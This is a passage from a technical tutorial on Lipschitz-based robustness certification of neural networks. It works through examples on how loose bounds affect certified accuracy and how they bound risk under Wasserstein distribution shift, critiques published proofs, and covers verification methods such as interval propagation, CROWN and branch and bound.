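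A local constant often reduces the second loss, because it excludes steep places outside the ball. It doesn't help here, because the steepest points of the two-neuron network are only 1.061 from x = 0. A ball small enough to exclude them can certify at most its own radius. In any larger ball, the local constant equals the global one, and the certified radius is again 1.095. Xu and Sivaranjani similarly note that the local bound for a deep network may be close to the global constant when the region is large. In their test, they computed local bounds for balls of eight sizes around each input, with radii from 1/2 down to 1/256.

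A local bound can still make up for a poor global one. For x between −1.08 and 1.08, the range of each neuron's slope alone gives L̂ = 0.940. This certifies the full radius of 1.08, which is larger than the radius LipSDP's global bound certifies.

Using different slopes for different parts of the path reduces the second loss. Within 0.5 of x = 0, the slope is at most 0.607, so the score falls by at most 0.304 there. At a slope of 0.934, the score needs at least another 0.769 of distance to fall the remaining 0.719. Together the two parts certify a radius of 1.269, more than the exact Lipschitz constant can certify when applied to the whole path.

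### How looseness lowers certified accuracy

To count towards certified accuracy at ε, an input needs a certified radius above ε. By the formula for the radius, this is a condition on the margin:

certified accuracy at ε = share of test inputs that are correct and have a margin above √2 L̂ε.

Brau and colleagues define the margin as the score of the true class minus the highest other score. Misclassified inputs then have a negative margin, so they don't count toward certified accuracy.

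A Lipschitz bound that is loose by a factor of κ raises the margin needed for certification from √2 Lε to κ√2 Lε. Inputs with margins between these two values lose their certificates, so the drop in certified accuracy depends on how many inputs fall in this range.

Suppose a model classifies every test input correctly, and the exact constant would require a margin of 0.2 at the chosen radius. If the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, certified accuracy is 1 − 0.2κ until it reaches zero at κ = 5. The last two columns cover the case where all the margins are equal.

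| κ | Margin required | Margins even on [0, 1] | All margins 0.3 | All margins 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A factor of 2 can thus cost everything or nothing, and one can't tell which from κ alone.

The threshold depends only on the product of L̂ and ε, so doubling L̂ has the same effect as doubling ε. The accuracy lost to a looser bound can therefore be read from published results at larger radii. For a GloRo network on CIFAR-10, Losch and colleagues report certified accuracies of 59.6%, 40.8% and 24.8% at radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. If the bound had been three times as large, certified accuracy at the smallest radius would have been 24.8%, a loss of 34.8 points. A network made of SLL layers, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, has certified accuracies of 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% at the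 same radii. Tripling its bound would lower certified accuracy at the smallest radius by 14.5 points.

The LipLT experiments include a more extreme case. Fazlyab and colleagues certified 63.37% of the MNIST test images at radius 1.58 with LipLT's pair constants. For the same network, they could certify barely 1% with the product bound's pair constants, which were about 4.2 times as large on average.

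### When certificates rank models wrongly

κ differs from model to model, so certified radii can put two models in the wrong order. Compare the two-neuron network at x = 0 with the linear classifier g(x) = 0.7 − x, using the product of norms for both. For the linear classifier this bound is exact. Its margin is 0.7 and its slope has size 1, so the certified radius is 0.7, which is also the true distance. The two-neuron network gets a radius of 0.511, although its true distance of 1.533 is more than twice as large. At ε = 0.6 a certifier would accept the linear classifier and return "unknown" for the more robust network.

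The same reversal can happen over a whole test set. Suppose models A and B classify every input correctly, with margins spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every margin shrinks at the maximum rate the model's exact Lipschitz constant allows. The exact constants then give the true distances to the decision boundary. With these constants, certifying an input at the chosen radius requires a margin of 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B.

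| Model | Truly robust | κ | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 3 | 40% |
| B | 60% | 1.1 | 56% |

Anyone choosing by certified accuracy would pick B. Both certificates are sound, so no soundness check would reveal the mistake.

Chiron and colleagues state that certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy under attack. So if one model's certified accuracy is higher than another's accuracy under attack, the first model is more robust on those test inputs, however loose the certificates are.

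*Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) reports certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for three trained defences on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. GloRo had a certified accuracy of 58.4% and an accuracy under attack of 69.2%. The older method KW had 50.9% and 56.2%. GloRo's certified accuracy is higher than KW's accuracy under attack, so GloRo is more robust on this test set. A third method, BCP, had 51.3% and 60.8%. GloRo's true robust accuracy could be as low as 58.4% and BCP's as high as 60.8%, so these results don't show which of the two is more robust.

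### Measuring how loose a certificate is

Nobody can compute κ exactly for a large network, because that would require L. But a lower bound on L puts an upper limit on κ. Losch and colleagues obtain one as follows:

1. Draw 4,000 pairs of training images.
2. For each pair, compute the change in a score difference between the two images and divide it by the distance between them.
3. Adjust both images in 1,000 optimisation steps to make this ratio as large as possible.
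4. Keep the largest ratio found over all pairs.

They divide the result by L̂ and call the ratio tightness. The true tightness L / L̂ is at least as high as the measured one, because the search may have missed a steeper point. The table lists upper limits on κ derived from some of their figures. Like SLL, SOC and CPL build layers with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

| Model | Measured tightness | κ at most about | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
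|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo, Tiny-ImageNet | 47% | 2.13 | 22.4% | not reported |
| GloRo, CIFAR-10 | 71% | 1.41 | 59.6% | 24.8% |
| CPL, CIFAR-10 | 78% | 1.29 | 64.4% | 33.0% |
| SOC, CIFAR-10 | 86% | 1.17 | 62.6% | 36.0% |
| SLL, CIFAR-10 | 88% | 1.14 | 65.8% | 51.3% |

These bounds are much tighter than the product bounds for the random networks discussed earlier, which could be more than a thousand times too large. The training of all five networks took the bound into account.

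Tightness doesn't explain most of the differences in certified accuracy, though, and the margins matter at least as much. SOC and SLL are almost equally tight, yet SLL's certified accuracy is 15 points higher at the largest radius. CPL's measured tightness is lower than SOC's, but its certified accuracy is higher at the smallest radius.

The figures also measure only the first kind of loss. Leino and colleagues also searched for lower bounds on local constants. For their CIFAR-10 GloRo network, L̂ was 15.8, the lower bound on L was 11.0, and the local constants averaged at least 3.7. So κ is at most 1.44, while L̂ could be up to 4.3 times the average local constant. This suggests more room to improve the second factor than the first, but a weak search for the local constants would produce the same numbers.

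Attacks measure the combined looseness from the two losses. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* reports an average ratio of 3.4 between optimised and certified radii. This average covers 82 of 100 samples. It leaves out the 18 where the attack reached its search limit of 5 pixels without finding a failure, so the average over all 100 may be higher. For two of the 82 samples, the ratio was below 1, which means that either the certificates are false or the search measured the distance wrongly. The high average doesn't justify ignoring these two samples.

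Subtracting certified accuracy from accuracy under attack gives the largest share of a test set that could be robust without having a certificate. Leino and colleagues report an MNIST classifier, trained without any defence, that had 96.9% accuracy under attack at radius 0.3 but 0.0% certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

In small networks, the true distance can be found almost exactly. As Brau and colleagues note, a complete verifier can locate it by repeated halving. In the two-neuron network, the true distance lies between the certified radius of 0.511 and the known failure at 1.6, an interval of length 1.089. The verifier checks whether the network is robust at the midpoint, which determines which half contains the true distance, and the process repeats on that half. Ten checks narrow the interval to about 0.001. Dividing the true distance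 by the certified radius then gives the looseness at that input, with a small error. This measurement doesn't carry over to larger networks, where the slack in each layer multiplies through more layers.

Proving that a certificate is loose requires either exact verification or a second sound method that gives a better bound. None of the searches can prove it, because a wide gap may only mean that the attack was weak.

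| Comparison | What it proves |
|---|---|
| L̂ divided by a lower bound on L | κ is at most this ratio |
| Attack distance divided by certified radius | Total looseness at this input is at most this ratio |
| Accuracy under attack minus certified accuracy | At most this share of inputs is robust but uncertified |
| True distance divided by certified radius | Total looseness at this input equals this ratio |
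| L̂ divided by a smaller sound bound | κ is at least this ratio |

The last comparison needs no attack. On the MNIST network from the LipLT experiments, the product bound for the whole score vector gave √2 L̂ = 2,760, while LipLT's pair constants averaged 64. Because LipLT's constants are upper bounds on the true ones, 2,760 is at least 43 times the average true pair constant.

A certified radius can also be small because the network really is fragile. Brau and colleagues show this for one CIFAR-10 image and an ordinary ResNet-56, a widely used 56-layer image classifier. The margin is 10.2, but it falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. No sound certificate for this image can exceed that distance, and any sound Lipschitz constant for the two classes involved must be at least 10.2 / 0.07, or about 146. On the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a margin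 of only about 0.34, a thirtieth of the ResNet's, but its certified radius is 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ResNet fails.

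## From a Lipschitz bound to a bound on risk under distribution shift

A certified radius covers a single input, but a deployed model receives a whole population of inputs, which may differ from the population its developers tested it on. The same L̂ limits how much worse the model can do on average, if we know how far apart the two populations are.

A model that does worse on average has a higher risk, which is its expected loss under a given distribution of inputs and labels. The distance between two distributions is usually measured by the Wasserstein distance W1. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2019) explains it as the least total work needed to turn one pile of dirt into another, where the work of moving a unit of dirt is the distance it travels. W1 is at most 0.1 for a shift that moves every input by 0.1, and also for one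 that moves 10% of the inputs by 1 and leaves the rest unchanged.

### Deriving the bound

Suppose that inputs move but keep their labels, as when a photograph of a cat becomes blurred. Let ρ be the largest average distance they may move, and let L_loss be the largest rate at which the loss changes with the score. For each example:

1. The score changes by at most L̂ times the distance the input moves.
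2. The loss changes by at most L_loss times the change in the score.
3. Averaged over all examples, the distance is at most ρ.

Hence

new risk ≤ old risk + ρ · L_loss · L̂.

Kuhn and colleagues derive the same inequality from the Kantorovich–Rubinstein theorem. According to this theorem, W1 is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1. Dividing a loss with Lipschitz constant L by L gives such a function, so the average loss can change by at most L times W1.

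### What the slack in L̂ costs

To try this on the two-neuron network, we need a loss. Counting errors won't do, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 where the score crosses zero and so has no Lipschitz constant. The clipped hinge loss replaces the jump with a ramp:

loss = min(1, max(0, 1 − y·f(x))), where the label y is +1 or −1.

The loss is 0 when the score is on the correct side by at least 1, and it is 1 whenever the answer is wrong. In between, it has a slope of magnitude 1, so L_loss = 1. The loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error, so an upper bound on the risk is also an upper bound on the error rate.

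Suppose every label in a population is positive, and 95% of the examples are at x = 0, where the score is 1.023 and the loss is 0. The other 5% are at x = 2, where the network is wrong and the loss is 1. The risk before the shift is 0.05. If inputs move by ρ = 0.1 on average, the risk after the shift is at most 0.25 with the product bound L̂ = 2, 0.15 with LipSDP's L̂ = 1, and 0.1434 with L̂ = 0.934.

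The faulty version of LipSDP accepts L̂ = 0, which would mean that the risk cannot rise for any population. But moving a positive example from −1 to −1.1 raises its loss from 0.536 to 0.629. If all the examples were at −1, moving them to −1.1 would raise the risk by the same 0.093, with ρ only 0.1.

The part of the bound that comes from overestimating L is

ρ · L_loss · (L̂ − L).

For the product bound this is 0.107, more than half of the allowed rise of 0.2. The slack grows in proportion to ρ, so a loose L̂ may matter little for a small shift but make the certificate useless for a larger one.

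For a loss between 0 and 1, the certificate becomes vacuous once

ρ · L_loss · L̂ ≥ 1 − old risk.

With an old risk of 0.05, the certificate becomes vacuous at ρ = 0.475 for L̂ = 2 and at about 1.017 for L̂ = 0.934. Deep networks reach this threshold at much smaller ρ. For the random 20-layer network with a product bound of 5,187, the same loss and old risk would give a vacuous certificate from ρ = 0.000184 onwards. LipSDP-Neuron's bound of 3.20 on the same network would keep the certificate informative up to ρ = 0.296.

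Widening the ramp also lowers L_loss, but it raises the old risk. If the loss reaches 0 only at a score of 2, L_loss falls to ½ and the product bound limits the rise in risk to 0.1. But the examples at x = 0 then have a loss of 0.488, so the old risk is 0.514 and the bound on the new risk is 0.614. The best ramp for this population ends at 1.023, the score of those examples.

### A proof that leaves out the labels

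Gokavarapu and colleagues try to prove a bound of the same form for any network with a sound Lipschitz bound, however loose, but their proof has a gap.

The gap concerns labels. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes while the probability of each label at a given input stays the same. Under this assumption, an input that moves is labeled according to its new position, whereas the blurred photograph keeps its original label.

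Their Lemma 3.8 uses the function g(x), the expected loss at x, averaged over the labels that occur there. If g has a slope of at most L_loss · L̂, the risk bound follows. The proof compares two inputs x and x′ by writing

g(x) − g(x′) = average of [loss(f(x), Y) − loss(f(x′), Y)], with Y drawn from the labels at x.

By definition, g(x′) averages over the labels at x′, which may differ from those at x. The true difference therefore has two parts, one from the change in the score with the labels held fixed and one from the change in the labels with the score held fixed. The proof includes only the part from the score.

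A constant predictor shows how much this matters. Let f(x) = 1 everywhere, so that L̂ = 0 is exact, and let the correct label be positive below 0 and negative above. All the old inputs are at −0.01 and all the new ones are at 0.01. The old risk is 0 and ρ is 0.02, so the lemma gives a bound of 0 on the new risk, but the new risk is 1 because every answer is wrong.

The lemma's bound still fails when the old population includes labels for inputs above 0. If 0.1% of the old inputs are at 0.01, the bound becomes 0.001, but the new risk is still 1.

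Gokavarapu and colleagues give a similar example, in which changing the label of every input raises a constant predictor's risk from 0 to 1. They conclude that the failure comes from violating covariate shift. In the example above, the labelling rule stays the same, so covariate shift alone does not prevent the failure.

### Repairing the bound

The simplest repair is to assume that labels stay fixed when the inputs shift, as in the derivation at the start of this section. Gokavarapu and colleagues assume this in their worked example with a linear model, where each input from the old sample keeps its label, and the bound holds there. The assumption is reasonable for blur, noise and changes of camera, but not for a medical model moved to a hospital with older patients, because age changes how likely the disease is.

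For covariate shift, the bound needs a term for how fast the label probabilities change. Suppose there are two classes, and let η(x) be the probability of a positive label at x. If η has Lipschitz constant L_η and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the missing part of g(x) − g(x′) is at most L_η times the distance. This gives

new risk ≤ old risk + ρ · (L_loss · L̂ + L_η).

Where labels flip abruptly, as in the example, L_η is infinite and the bound is useless, as it should be. If the probability of a positive label rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.5, L_η is 2. With ρ = 0.1, this adds 0.2, so a bound of 0.15 becomes 0.35.

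Improving L̂ does not reduce the new term, because that term is a property of the population and can't be computed from the network's weights. Someone therefore has to justify a value for it from knowledge of the task. Gokavarapu and colleagues warn that, without an assumption about labels, one needs a term that cannot be determined from unlabelled data.

Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, instead lets labels change, and measures a shift by the distance the inputs move plus a penalty for changing the labels. An infinite penalty keeps the labels fixed. If the penalty for flipping one label is c and the loss lies between 0 and 1, the bound allows risk to rise by ρ times the larger of L_loss · L̂ and 1/c. With c = 0.5 this factor is at least 2, so for the two-neuron network an L̂ of 1 would give no better a bound than an L̂ of 2.

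### A slope inferred from a range

The risk bound takes L̂ as an input, which Gokavarapu and colleagues suggest verifiers could supply. A verifier bounds a network's largest and smallest output over a region. In Lemma 4.4, they divide the difference between these two by the radius r of a ball inside the region and use the result as a bound on the slope.

The function h(x) = 0.01 · sin(1000x) is a counterexample to the lemma. On the interval from −1 to 1, its outputs range from −0.01 to 0.01 and r is 1, so the lemma bounds the slope by 0.02. The true slope at x = 0 is 10. Moving an input from 0 to 0.00157 changes the output by 0.01, about 300 times the change that bound allows.

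The proof uses the fact that two points in the ball differ in output by at most the range and are at most 2r apart, but an upper bound on the ratio of output difference to distance requires a lower bound on the distance. An output range therefore limits the slope between points that are far apart but not between close ones. Replacing r by 2r if necessary, as suggested in the proof, does not fix this, and no other constant factor can, because faster oscillation can make the true slope arbitrarily large without changing the range.

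A sound alternative is to bound the slopes themselves, layer by layer, as LipSDP and the ECLipsE methods do. Gokavarapu and colleagues mention layerwise slope certificates as a sharper option, and these can be used directly in their main argument.

A correct bound on the slope within a region can still give an invalid bound on risk, because a W1 shift can move a few inputs far outside that region. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the two-neuron network's slope is at most 0.607. For the population with 95% of its examples at 0, this slope would limit the rise in risk to 0.0607 at ρ = 0.1, but a shift of that size can raise the risk by 0.0652 by moving some examples out of the interval. A local bound is valid here only if the region contains every input that the new population could include. For images, the region could be all images with pixel values between 0 and 1.

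The same paper also has a bound that is sound but needlessly loose. An additive model is a sum of functions that each take one input, such as x₁ + x₂. Gokavarapu and colleagues measure distance by adding up the absolute changes to the inputs, and they bound the model's Lipschitz constant by the sum of the components' constants. For x₁ + x₂ this gives 2. But changing x₁ by a and x₂ by b changes the output by at most |a| + |b|, which is the distance, so the true constant is 1. In general, the largest of the components' constants is a valid bound. For ten components with equal constants, the paper's bound on the rise in risk is ten times larger than necessary.

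### When the exact constant gives the exact answer

With the exact L, the bound for our population is 0.1434, while the true worst case is 0.1152. To raise the loss of an example at x = 0 from 0 to 1, the shift must move it to x = 1.533, so an average movement of 0.1 is enough to move 0.1/1.533, or 6.5%, of the examples that far. No other shift raises the loss more per unit of distance. Spreading the movement evenly would not raise the loss, since the score at x = 0.1 is still above 1 and the loss there is still 0.

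Chu, Lin and Toh (2024), in *Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization and its tractable regularization formulations*, show that the Lipschitz bound is exact if every data point has a destination, at least ρ away, to which the loss rises at the full rate L or arbitrarily close to it. If the destination is a distance d away, the worst shift moves a share ρ/d of the examples there and leaves the rest where they are. This share can't exceed 1, so d must be at least ρ.

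A linear model with the ordinary hinge loss, which has no upper limit, meets the condition for every ρ. A loss with an upper limit cannot, because the risk eventually has no room left to rise. One of their examples is a loss that is 0 up to z = −1, climbs with slope ½ to reach 1 at z = 1, and stays there:

- If all the data are at z = 0, the bound is exact up to ρ = 1. After that the true rise stays at ½ while the bound keeps growing.
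- If all the data are at z = −3, an example must travel 4 units to raise its loss by 1. The worst-case rise is then ρ/4 up to ρ = 4, half of what the global slope of ½ allows.

For this reason Chu and colleagues use a smaller constant, the steepest average slope from a data point to any other point. In the two-neuron network, when all examples are at x = −1, close to the steepest part of the curve, the worst-case rise at ρ = 0.1 is 0.0932 and the Lipschitz bound with L = 0.9335 is 0.0934. When the examples are at 0, the bound with the same constant overstates the worst-case rise by 43%. The tightness of a risk bound therefore depends on where the data are as well as on κ.

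*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Nonparametric Regression* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) gives two other conditions for exactness. One is that the loss keeps rising at rate L arbitrarily far away, so that the shift can use its whole budget to move a tiny share of examples very far. The other, meant for bounded data, is that the loss rises at rate L from some point with data near it to another point at least a fixed distance τ away.

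As printed, the condition for bounded data is too weak. Suppose all the data are at 0, and the loss is 0 at z = 0, rises with slope 1 until z = 1, and then stays flat. The condition holds with τ = 1, so for ρ = 2 the lemma gives a rise of 2 in a loss that never exceeds 1. Chu and colleagues' condition avoids this because it ties the distance to ρ and applies to every data point.

### Lower bounds on the worst case

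Nobody knows the worst-case risk of a real network, so it helps to bound it from both sides. Any explicit shift within the budget gives a lower bound, just as an attack does for a single input. Kuhn and colleagues search over shifts that move each sample to a new point, by at most ρ on average.

Chu and colleagues give a bracket that shows what determines the gap. Let Lᵢ be the steepest average slope from data point i, and suppose that each Lᵢ occurs at a distance of at least ρ. Then

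ρ · (average of the Lᵢ) ≤ worst-case rise ≤ ρ · (largest Lᵢ).

Suppose half the examples are at 0, where Lᵢ is 0.652, and half are at −1, where it is about 0.932. At ρ = 0.1, the bracket runs from 0.0792 to 0.0933. The true worst case is about 0.0928, close to the upper bound, because the shift can use its whole budget on the more vulnerable half, while the lower bound gives both halves the same budget.

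Another common estimate multiplies ρ by the size of the loss's gradient at the data. This takes little compute, but Chu points out that it is only a first-order approximation and can be too low. In the population with examples at 0 and 2, the loss is flat at both places, so the gradient estimate is 0, but the true worst-case rise is 0.0652. Liu and colleagues explain that, unlike a pointwise perturbation, a W1 shift can vary how much weight moves to particular points, so steep regions far from the data still matter.

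### Concave certificates

To improve on the exact Lipschitz constant, a certificate has to account for how the loss grows with distance. Chu's concave certificate does this in three steps:

1. For each distance t, find the largest rise in loss, Δ(t), that is possible within distance t of any data point.
2. Draw the lowest concave curve C that lies on or above Δ. (A concave curve never bends upwards.)
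3. Read off C(ρ), which is an upper bound on the rise in risk.

Moving an example a distance d raises its loss by at most C(d). When C is concave, the average of C(d) over all examples is at most C of the average distance, which is at most C(ρ).

For the population with examples at 0 and 2, C rises linearly from 0 at t = 0 to 1 at t = 1.533 and is flat afterwards. At ρ = 0.1 it gives the true worst case, 0.0653 after rounding up. Chu's corresponding lower bound is 0.0620, because it reserves 5% of the budget for the examples at x = 2, whose loss cannot rise further.

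Since Δ(t) is at most Lt, and Lt is concave in t, C(ρ) is at most Lρ. The certificate also works for some losses that have no Lipschitz constant. For example, if the loss is the square root of the error, changing the error by t raises the loss by at most √t.

Kuhn and colleagues give a formula for the exact worst case that leads to the same number. Charge a price γ for each unit of distance, and let every example move wherever its loss minus the charge is greatest:

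worst-case risk = min over γ ≥ 0 of [γρ + average over the data of max over x′ (loss at x′ − γ · distance to x′)].

Every value of γ gives a sound bound, and the best value gives the exact worst-case risk. At γ = L, no move raises the loss by more than γ times the distance moved, so the bound equals the Lipschitz bound. At γ = 0.6525, this is still true for every example in our population, so the bound falls to 0.0653 + 0.05. The inner maximum needs an upper bound, because a gradient search can miss the best destination, and the result may then be too low.

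Finding Δ exactly is as hard as exact verification. For deep networks, Chu therefore replaces Δ with an adversarial score, which is a concave upper bound on Δ, and combines these scores layer by layer. A single tanh neuron has the score 2 tanh(t/2), which is below its Lipschitz bound of t because tanh flattens out.

On the two-neuron network, the layerwise version barely improves on the product bound. It gives 4 tanh(t/2) for the whole network, which at ρ = 0.1 is 0.1999 instead of 0.2. It accounts for the flattening but treats the layers separately, so it ignores direction and is loose for the same reason as the product bound. The flattening only becomes noticeable for larger shifts. At ρ = 1 the layerwise version gives 1.849 instead of 2, but both bounds are vacuous there for a loss between 0 and 1.

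For this population, an intermediate bound comes from combining the slope of 0.607 near x = 0 with 0.934 elsewhere, which certified a radius of 1.269. An example at 0 must therefore move at least 1.269 before its loss can reach 1, and the same slopes keep its loss below the straight line to that point. This line is a valid concave curve, so the risk can rise by at most 0.1/1.269, or 0.079.

| Certificate at ρ = 0.1 | Allowed rise | New risk at most |
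|---|---|---|
| Product bound, L̂ = 2 | 0.2000 | 0.2500 |
| Layerwise adversarial score | 0.1999 | 0.2499 |
| LipSDP, L̂ = 1 | 0.1000 | 0.1500 |
| Exact constant, 0.934 | 0.0934 | 0.1434 |
| Concave curve from two slopes | 0.0790 | 0.1290 |
| Exact concave certificate | 0.0653 | 0.1153 |

Chu's own experiment has a more favourable result. A tanh network with two layers of 16 neurons learned to predict travel times to the centre of Madrid from the coordinates of 1,000 junctions. The adversarial score was below the Lipschitz bound for all shifts up to 0.001. This is one small network, and the comparison was with a Lipschitz bound, so it doesn't show how close either came to the true worst case. The shifts could also change the labels. Changing every travel time by one unit counted as a shift of only 0.0001, so the largest shift allowed an average change of 10 units.

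### Where ρ comes from

The bound multiplies L̂ by ρ, so doubling ρ loosens it as much as doubling L̂. Underestimating ρ makes the certificate unsound for the population on which the model is used. Gokavarapu and colleagues allow ρ to be either a design choice or an upper confidence limit from data. They promise an explicit term for finite samples in their introduction, but they leave its construction to the user.

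With a single input variable, the distance W1 between two samples of equal size is the average absolute difference between matching entries after both samples are sorted. For old inputs 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 and new inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, it is (0.1 + 0 + 0.2)/3 = 0.1. In several dimensions, finding the best matching is a linear program. The average distance between matched points is at least W1 for any valid matching, so stopping the program early with a poor matching overestimates the distance between the samples. This is safe because it only loosens the risk bound. Stopping the dual problem early is unsafe because it approaches W1 from below, and an underestimate can make the risk bound too small.

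When a certificate assumes fixed labels, a shift can be undetectable from unlabelled data. Suppose that half the old inputs are positives at −0.01 and half are negatives at 0.01, and that in the new population the positives are at 0.01 and the negatives at −0.01. The two input distributions are identical, so the W1 distance between them is 0, but every labelled example has moved by 0.02 and the risk can rise. The fixed-label bound therefore requires the distance between the labelled populations, while the bound with L_η requires only the distance between the input distributions.

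As Gokavarapu and colleagues note, a distance between samples certifies only the samples. Getting from there to the populations is easier than it may seem if one asks only for soundness. On average, the distance between two samples is at least the distance between their populations. Changing one of n inputs alters it by at most D/n, where D is the largest possible distance between two inputs. A standard concentration inequality (McDiarmid's) then gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

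W1 between populations ≤ W1 between samples + D · √((1/n + 1/m) · ln(1/δ) / 2),

where n and m are the sample sizes. For 10,000 inputs in each sample, values between 0 and 1 and δ = 0.05, the addition is 0.0174. For images with 784 pixels, D is 28 and the addition is 0.485, which with L̂ = 1 would use up half of the available range on its own.

Tightness is harder to achieve, because in many dimensions two samples from the same population are far apart. Kuhn and colleagues report that the distance between a sample of N points and its population shrinks only at the rate N^(−1/m), where m is the number of dimensions, and that no other set of N points can beat this rate. (In one or two dimensions, random samples converge more slowly than this formula implies.) For 60,000 images of 784 pixels each, the factor is 0.986, compared with 1 for a single image. Halving the distance would take 2⁷⁸⁴ times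 as many images. The distance shrinks faster for data that vary in only a few directions, but anyone who relies on the faster rate has to justify the smaller dimension.

The difficulty remains even with a formula for the population. Kuhn and colleagues cite a proof that computing the distance between a uniform distribution on a cube and a distribution on just two points is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic puzzle.

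Liu and colleagues describe results in which a much smaller ρ, of order N^(−1/2), is enough for models with a fixed number of parameters. Those results cover only the error from having a finite sample of the old population, so an allowance for any real change in the population has to be added.

If labelled examples from the new population are available, it is simpler to test the model on them. With 10,000 examples, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the new risk is at most 0.0123 above the measured value. This requires no L̂, no ρ and no assumption about how the labels behave. The old risk in the certificate also needs a Hoeffding margin, because it too is measured on a test set.

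The certificate is most useful before the new data exist, when one can choose the highest acceptable risk and solve for ρ. If the two-neuron network may have a risk of at most 0.2, the population can move by 0.075 with L̂ = 2, by 0.15 with L̂ = 1 and by 0.16 with the exact constant. Someone who knows the application can judge whether a shift of that size is plausible.

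## Tightening the bound for a network that is already trained

A Lipschitz certificate multiplies a slope by a distance. If only one ball matters, a verifier can instead compute a lower bound on the score over that ball directly. Like a local Lipschitz bound, this bound holds only inside the ball, but it can be far tighter than one from a global Lipschitz bound. More computing time can tighten it further without changing the weights.

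### Interval propagation

The cheapest method carries a range of possible values for every neuron through the network. If each input j to a layer lies within rⱼ of some centre, then output i lies within

Σⱼ |wᵢⱼ| rⱼ

of the value that the layer gives at the centres. ReLU and tanh never decrease, so applying them to both ends of a range gives the new range. The whole calculation takes about twice as much work as running the network once.

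For the two-neuron network and inputs within ε of 0, the first neuron outputs at least tanh(1 − ε) and the second outputs at most −tanh(1 − ε). The score is therefore at least 2 tanh(1 − ε) − 0.5, which is positive up to ε = 0.744. This radius is larger than the 0.511 from the product bound but smaller than the 1.023 from LipSDP.

The interval bound is loose because the two neurons reach their worst values at opposite ends of the interval. Cutting the interval into pieces reduces this mismatch. With one cut at 0, interval propagation certifies a radius of 1.267, more than the 1.095 from the exact Lipschitz constant. With cuts at −1, 0 and 1, it certifies 1.5, close to the true radius of 1.533.

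Splitting the input range works well when a network has only one input. A small colour photograph has 3,072 input values, and halving the range of each would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces. Verifiers for images therefore need a tighter bound on each piece and a different way of splitting the problem.

### The triangle relaxation

A network with two ReLUs shows how to do both. Let

h(x) = max(0, x + ½) − max(0, x) + 0.2, for x between −1 and 1.

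This network has the same weights as the two-neuron network, but different biases and ReLU instead of tanh. The score is 0.2 up to x = −½, rises to 0.7 at x = 0, and stays there, so the class never changes. Interval arithmetic does not prove this, because it bounds the first ReLU's output below by 0 and the second's above by 1, which gives a lower bound on the score of 0 − 1 + 0.2 = −0.8.

Write z for a ReLU's input and r for its output. If z can lie anywhere between l and u, with l < 0 < u, the neuron is undecided, because it may be active or inactive. The triangle relaxation replaces its bent graph with the region

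r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

This triangle is the smallest convex region that contains the graph. A neuron whose range doesn't include zero needs no relaxation.

The second ReLU has l = −1 and u = 1, so its output r₂ is at most (x + 1)/2. The first ReLU's output r₁ is at least 0 and at least x + ½. Linear programming finds that the lowest score these inequalities allow is −0.05. This occurs at x = −½ with r₁ = 0 and r₂ = ¼, although the second neuron actually outputs 0 at that x. The bound is much better than −0.8, but still too low to certify anything.

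The bound is sound because the minimum over a larger set cannot be higher than the real minimum. But the triangle contains every real behaviour only if l and u are valid. If a program wrongly used u = ½ for the second ReLU, the upper edge of the triangle would be (z + 1)/3. At z = 1 this would limit the output to ⅔, but the real neuron outputs 1, so the proof would no longer apply.

### Linear bound propagation

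Solving a linear program for every neuron of a large network is slow. CROWN, a widely used method, instead bounds each activation with one straight line below it and one above. It works backward from the output layer by layer, replacing each neuron with its lower line if its weight is positive and its upper line if its weight is negative. The result is a lower bound that is a linear function of the input, and its minimum over the ball is easy to compute.

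For the first ReLU in h, the line α(x + ½) is a valid lower bound for any slope α between 0 and 1. CROWN chooses α from the neuron's range. Here the range runs from −½ to 1½, which is mostly positive, so it chooses 1. This gives

h(x) ≥ (x + ½) − (x + 1)/2 + 0.2 = x/2 + 0.2,

with a minimum of −0.3 at x = −1. With α = ½ the terms in x cancel and the bound is −0.05 everywhere, as good as the linear program's. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent. Every slope it tries gives a sound bound, so stopping the search early costs only tightness.

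Propagation takes a few passes over the weights. A deep network needs more passes because the method needs a range for each hidden neuron before it can draw its lines. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) shows that CROWN and several similar methods differ only in which lines they use.

### Branch and bound

Splitting the problem on whether the second ReLU is active closes the remaining gap. If x ≤ 0, the second ReLU outputs 0, so the score is at least 0.2. If x ≥ 0, it outputs x and the first ReLU must be active, so the score is exactly 0.7. The smaller of the two bounds is 0.2, which is the true minimum.

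| Method | Lower bound on h |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −0.8 |
| CROWN with slope 1 | −0.3 |
| Triangle relaxation, or CROWN with slope ½ | −0.05 |
| Triangle relaxation after one split | 0.2 |
| True minimum | 0.2 |

The split works even though the first ReLU is still undecided for x ≤ 0. Its weight is positive, so only the lower edges of its triangle matter, and these match the graph of the ReLU itself.

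Branch and bound repeats such splits for as long as necessary:

1. Compute a lower bound for the current case. If it is positive, the case is finished.
2. Otherwise, look for a real input with a score of zero or below. If one exists, it refutes the property.
3. Otherwise, choose an undecided neuron, create one case where it is active and one where it is inactive, and return to step 1 for each.

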